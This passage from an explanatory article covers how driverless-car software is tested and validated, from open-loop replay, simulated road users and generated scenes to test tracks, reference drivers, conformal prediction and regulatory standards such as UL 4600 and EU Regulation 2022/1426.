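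The rate of 0.2 is also a clear-weather benchmark. If human drivers have twice as many serious crashes per mile in snow, showing that a policy matches them would take only half as many miles. Testers need to measure the human crash rate in snow before applying the formula there.

Companies commonly deal with this uncertainty by operating a few vehicles first and adding more if nothing unexpected happens, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025). This limits the harm from an undiscovered fault, but the fault also takes longer to find with fewer vehicles on the road.

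### Replaying recordings

Engineers can use a recording to test new software on a rare encounter without waiting for another one. In open-loop replay, the software receives the recorded scene and proposes a path, which engineers compare with the human driver's. The car in the recording always follows the human's path, so the replay doesn't test how the software handles the results of its own choices.

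Small errors can look harmless when each forecast starts again from the human driver's position. Suppose a policy drifts sideways by 10 centimetres every second. Over a three-second forecast, its error is only 30 centimetres. On a road, the same policy would be 1.5 metres off course after 15 seconds, which is enough to leave its lane.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained many driving networks and compared their errors on recordings with how well they drove in a simulator. The two were only loosely related, and networks with the same error could differ greatly in how well they drove.

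Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found a sharper conflict in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). They used nuPlan, a public benchmark that scores planners out of 100 in both kinds of test. Their rule-based planner scored about 92 in closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic but only 42 in open-loop testing. A simple network they trained to imitate human paths scored 86 in open-loop testing but 54 in closed-loop, so an engineer choosing by open-loop score would have picked the planner that drove much worse in simulation.

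Open-loop scores don't measure whether a policy can negotiate with other drivers, but they can still help engineers compare networks. Waymo's scaling study found that larger networks of the same design improved in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The scores are probably more reliable for comparing versions of one network than for comparing different designs.

Engineers can also let the tested car move freely while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. This catches the drifting policy, but it can overrate one that negotiates badly. Suppose a human driver in the recording edged into a left turn and an oncoming driver braked to make room. If the policy stays at the line during the replay, the oncoming car still brakes, and the policy gets a gap it did nothing to create. The test can also report a conflict that real drivers would have avoided, as with the paths that Waymo's raters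 judge.

Reconstructed crashes are a more demanding test. Waymo rebuilt fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The second result is more informative because the other driver's dangerous move stays in the scene. But the test covers only situations in which humans failed, so it misses those that only a driverless car would get into, such as stopping halfway across a junction because its prediction changed.

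### Simulated drivers who react

Testing negotiation requires simulated people, called sim agents, who respond to the car. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) introduced a public competition for building them. The competition requires agents that can respond to whatever the car does, and it defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. A model in which every driver is average would therefore be unrealistic, even if each one behaved plausibly.

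Each entry receives one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 different versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring software then compares these with what happened, as *UniMM* (2025) explains, using three groups of measurements:

- movement, such as speed, acceleration and turning
- interaction, which covers the distance to the nearest object, collisions and the time remaining before one
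- position on the map, including the distance to the road edge and whether a vehicle leaves the road

For each measurement, the software builds a histogram from the simulated versions and looks up the recorded value. If a car in the recording came within 4 metres of another and 8 of the 32 simulated versions fall into the same range, the recorded value has an estimated likelihood of 25%. A weighted combination of the results gives the realism score, and higher is better.

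| Sim agents | Realism score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Every road user keeps a constant velocity | 0.399 | *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) |
| CNeVA, whose behaviour engineers can adjust | 0.715 | *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* |
| Self-play alone | 0.68 | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) |
| Self-play guided by some human data | 0.725 | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |
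| SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving | 0.755 | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |

In self-play, agents learn by driving among copies of themselves. The figures come from two papers that may have used different sets of scenes, so small differences between them mean little. Scores from the first competition aren't comparable with these figures, because Waymo has since revised the measure. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports a score of 0.517 for that year's winning entry.

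SMART's agents, the most realistic by this score, collided more often than the self-play agents and completed fewer of their drives. This is a serious fault for testing if the collisions happen for the wrong reasons. An agent that hits the driverless car because it drifted out of its lane isn't modelling a distracted person, and engineers who tune a policy to avoid such agents may make it worse at handling real drivers. CNeVA's remaining gap to the leading entries was also mostly in collisions and driving off the road.

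The score has other gaps. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that it covers only selected road users, favouring those with long enough recordings. The paper adds checks for abnormal behaviour by every moving agent. Eight seconds is also too short for some standoffs, since the robotaxi that confused a family at the kerb stood still for 11 seconds.

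Rare behaviour has little effect on an average score, even though it determines whether a bold policy is safe. If one driver in 100 fails to brake for a turning car, a model in which everybody brakes will be wrong about only 1% of drivers. Even if a perfect model simulated the scene 32 times, there would be only about a 27% chance that at least one simulation included a driver who fails to brake.

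Suppose a policy turns left into gaps of 4 seconds and relies on the oncoming driver to slow down. Engineers simulate 10 million turns, every simulated driver brakes, and there are no crashes. The zero-crash formula puts the risk below 0.3 crashes per million turns with 95% confidence. If one real driver in 1,000 is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the true rate could be as high as 1,000 per million. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error, because the simulated drivers would still always brake.

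To guard against this, a company could compare its agents with real drivers on the particular behaviour the policy relies on. If 3% of drivers at one type of junction refuse to make room when a car edges out, about 3% of the agents should refuse too. Engineers can then repeat the test with 6% and 12% refusing. If the crash rate rises sharply, the policy relies too much on other drivers making room.

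### Inventing rare scenes

Some scenes are too rare or too dangerous to record. *The Waymo World Model*, a company post from February 2026, describes a way to generate them. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how a scene will look as a vehicle moves through it. Waymo adapted its version from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model, to produce both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or add objects with a written prompt, rearrange the road and other road users, or make the car drive differently. The examples include a tornado and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

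These tests measure whether the software can recognise and respond to situations it has rarely or never encountered, which partly makes up for the shortage of recordings made in snow. Even with realistic images of snow, a policy can score better than it should if the simulated drivers brake as though the road were dry, so engineers have to check friction and the drivers' behaviour separately.

Generated scenes also don't show how often a situation occurs on real roads. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of generated encounters with sliding cars. If a real fleet meets a sliding car once in every 10,000 winter crossings, that failure rate would lead to about two failures per million crossings. If the fleet meets one in every 1,000 crossings, it would lead to about 20.

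In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used simulated drivers that behave dangerously much more often than real ones, and weighted each crash to correct for the difference. If a dangerous move happens 100 times as often as in real traffic, a crash that follows from it counts as one-hundredth of a crash. They report that this method estimated crash rates between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation.

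The method avoids the wait for rare events, but the estimate still depends on the model of human drivers. If the model gives a dangerous move a tenth of its real probability, crashes caused by that move will get a tenth of the weight they should. A move with zero probability in the model won't appear at all.

### Test tracks

On a track, the tyres, brakes and sensors are real. Engineers can wet or ice the surface, have another car approach a crossing at a set speed, and measure where both vehicles stop. These tests are the best way to check a simulator's assumptions about grip. If the simulated car stops in 31 metres and the real one needs 42 on the same icy surface, the simulated encounters were too easy.

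Test tracks are less useful for testing negotiation. The people in the other cars are usually professionals following a script, and they know the approaching car is driverless. They may react faster than a commuter, or give way more readily because they don't want to damage a test vehicle. A policy that relies on other drivers' courtesy will therefore look good in these tests.

A track also allows few repetitions. If each staged encounter takes five minutes to set up and run, a team working eight hours a day can complete 96. If the team sees no failures in a month of 20 working days, it can conclude from the zero-crash formula only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 640. Feng and colleagues partly avoided this limit by driving a real car on a track while its software received simulated traffic. This combined real vehicle motion with a larger choice of encounters, but the simulated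 drivers were only as realistic as their model.

### Grading a move when competent drivers disagree

Each of these tests needs a way to decide whether the car did well. Crashes and stops at red lights are easy to grade, but good drivers may disagree about whether to go when the second driver at the crossroads has slowed to 15 miles an hour.

One solution is to compare the policy with how an attentive human driver would have handled the same conflict. Waymo uses a reference it calls NIEON, a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. In a 2022 study of 16 reconstructed conflicts, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimated that this driver would have avoided 10 crashes (62.5%) and Waymo's software 12 (75%). The difference is small, but NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking away.

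UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, describes a reference driver. When another vehicle cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The automated system should avoid any crash that this driver could have avoided.

Both models describe how quickly a driver responds once a conflict has begun. At an unmarked crossroads, the harder decision comes earlier, when the driver chooses whether to enter. A reference driver for that decision would need rules about how much evidence that others will yield is enough, and competent drivers differ on this.

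Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Suppose that 10% of drivers cause half of all crashes. The other 90% then crash at only 56% of the average rate, so a driverless car that is 30% safer than average would still be worse than most drivers. Waymo's safety margins in warm cities are well above 30%, but nobody has measured such a margin on snow.

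British courts already use a similar idea. Driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and a court can decide whether a particular case meets that standard. A company testing millions of simulated encounters needs a rule it can apply without a court. Under the Act, a vehicle drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, and the authorities decide how low that is.

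A test of ambiguous encounters can reasonably accept more than one answer. Waymo's raters already score several paths for the same scene. For the crossroads, a panel could watch the encounter only up to the moment of decision, and each member could mark which actions are acceptable. If seven of ten accept going and nine accept waiting, the policy passes with either. It fails if it chooses an action that almost no one accepts, even if luck prevents a crash.

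The grade should also include effects on other people, such as how hard the other driver had to brake and how long everyone waited. Otherwise a policy could pass every test by never entering a junction. The grade should cover many encounters, because a single one can't distinguish reasonable caution from the excessive caution of a car that waits every time 70% of competent drivers would go.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

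Conformal prediction offers something that looks like a way around these difficulties, a mathematical guarantee about how often a forecast will be right. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it, and it can be added to any predictor without retraining. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Engineers run the predictor on encounters that it wasn't trained on, and record its error in each. Suppose there are 999.
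2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, they take the 950th, which might be 3.2 metres.
3. From then on, the software draws a circle with a radius of 3.2 metres around each predicted position.

The circle will contain the other car's true position with a probability of at least 95%. If the next encounter comes from the same source as the 999 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is among the 950 smallest is 950 in 1,000. This holds even for a bad predictor, though its circles will be larger.

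*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that keeps a robot outside the regions where others might be. At a crossroads, however, a circle of 3.2 metres could include both a car that has stopped short and one that has entered. The forecast's guarantee still holds, but the forecast doesn't indicate who will go first. Engineers can apply conformal prediction to the other driver's choice instead, so that the software outputs "yield", "go" or both, and the car waits when the output is both.

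The guarantee is also an average over all encounters. Suppose that 1% of encounters are in snow, and that the circles contain the car in 96% of encounters on clear roads but never in snow. Total coverage is 0.99 × 96%, or just over 95%, so a 95% guarantee still holds even though every prediction in snow fails. Calibrating separately on snowy encounters fixes this if there are enough of them. For 99.9% coverage, at least 999 are needed.

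The proof's only assumption is that the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration errors, and distribution shift breaks it. If the calibration encounters come from Phoenix and the car is now in Denver, the next error will probably be larger than most, and coverage could fall to any level. The assumption also fails when the car changes how other people behave. A planner that relies on its circles may drive more boldly than the cars in the calibration data did, and other drivers will respond to it differently.

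Two methods can partly restore coverage when conditions change. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. This requires knowing how much more common each kind of case has become, and it assumes that drivers still respond the same way to the same circumstances. The method can't correct predictions for icy roads if the calibration data contain no ice. Gibbs and Candès (2021) instead widen the prediction region after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. Over a long run, this brings the miss rate back to its target without any assumption about how conditions have changed. But the software has to miss several times before the region is wide enough, and one of those misses could cause a crash at a junction.

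### What the standards and rules require

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no component has failed. Zoox's overconfident prediction about a car creeping out of a driveway is an example, because the sensors and computers were working as designed. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and not hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They must also look for triggering conditions, such as a snow-covered stop line, that could make a software limitation hazardous. Finally, they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, though the standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate.

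UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. An independent assessor reviews it. A company might claim that its software predicts yielding well enough on packed snow, and would have to explain how it tested this and what could make the claim false. The standard also calls for indicators that the company monitors after launch, such as how often drivers yield when the software predicts a 95% chance that they will. If that figure drops to 80% after the first snowfall, the company can learn, before anyone is hurt, that part of its argument has failed.

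UL 4600 doesn't specify which tests to run or what score is good enough, so the result depends heavily on the assessor. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether new software is ready, and crash statistics as a check afterwards. This division is sensible because the statistics can't cover a version that hasn't driven yet. Outsiders can examine the statistics much more easily than the safety case.

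A broader UN regulation for automated driving takes a similar approach. The draft that a UN working party approved in January 2026 combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring once the vehicles are in service. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 already applies to fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk in the vehicle's operational design domain, and authorities check the manufacturer's safety management, its simulation tools and the vehicle's behaviour in physical tests. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible for how it uses them, which gives an authority grounds to ask how the simulated drivers compare with real ones.

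The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A company would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this from driving alone, according to the zero-event formula. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is roughly 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026 in all its cities. A company applying to run robotaxis in Munich in winter therefore has to make its case mostly with simulation, track tests and audits, and the authority has to judge whether the simulated drivers behave like real drivers in Bavaria.
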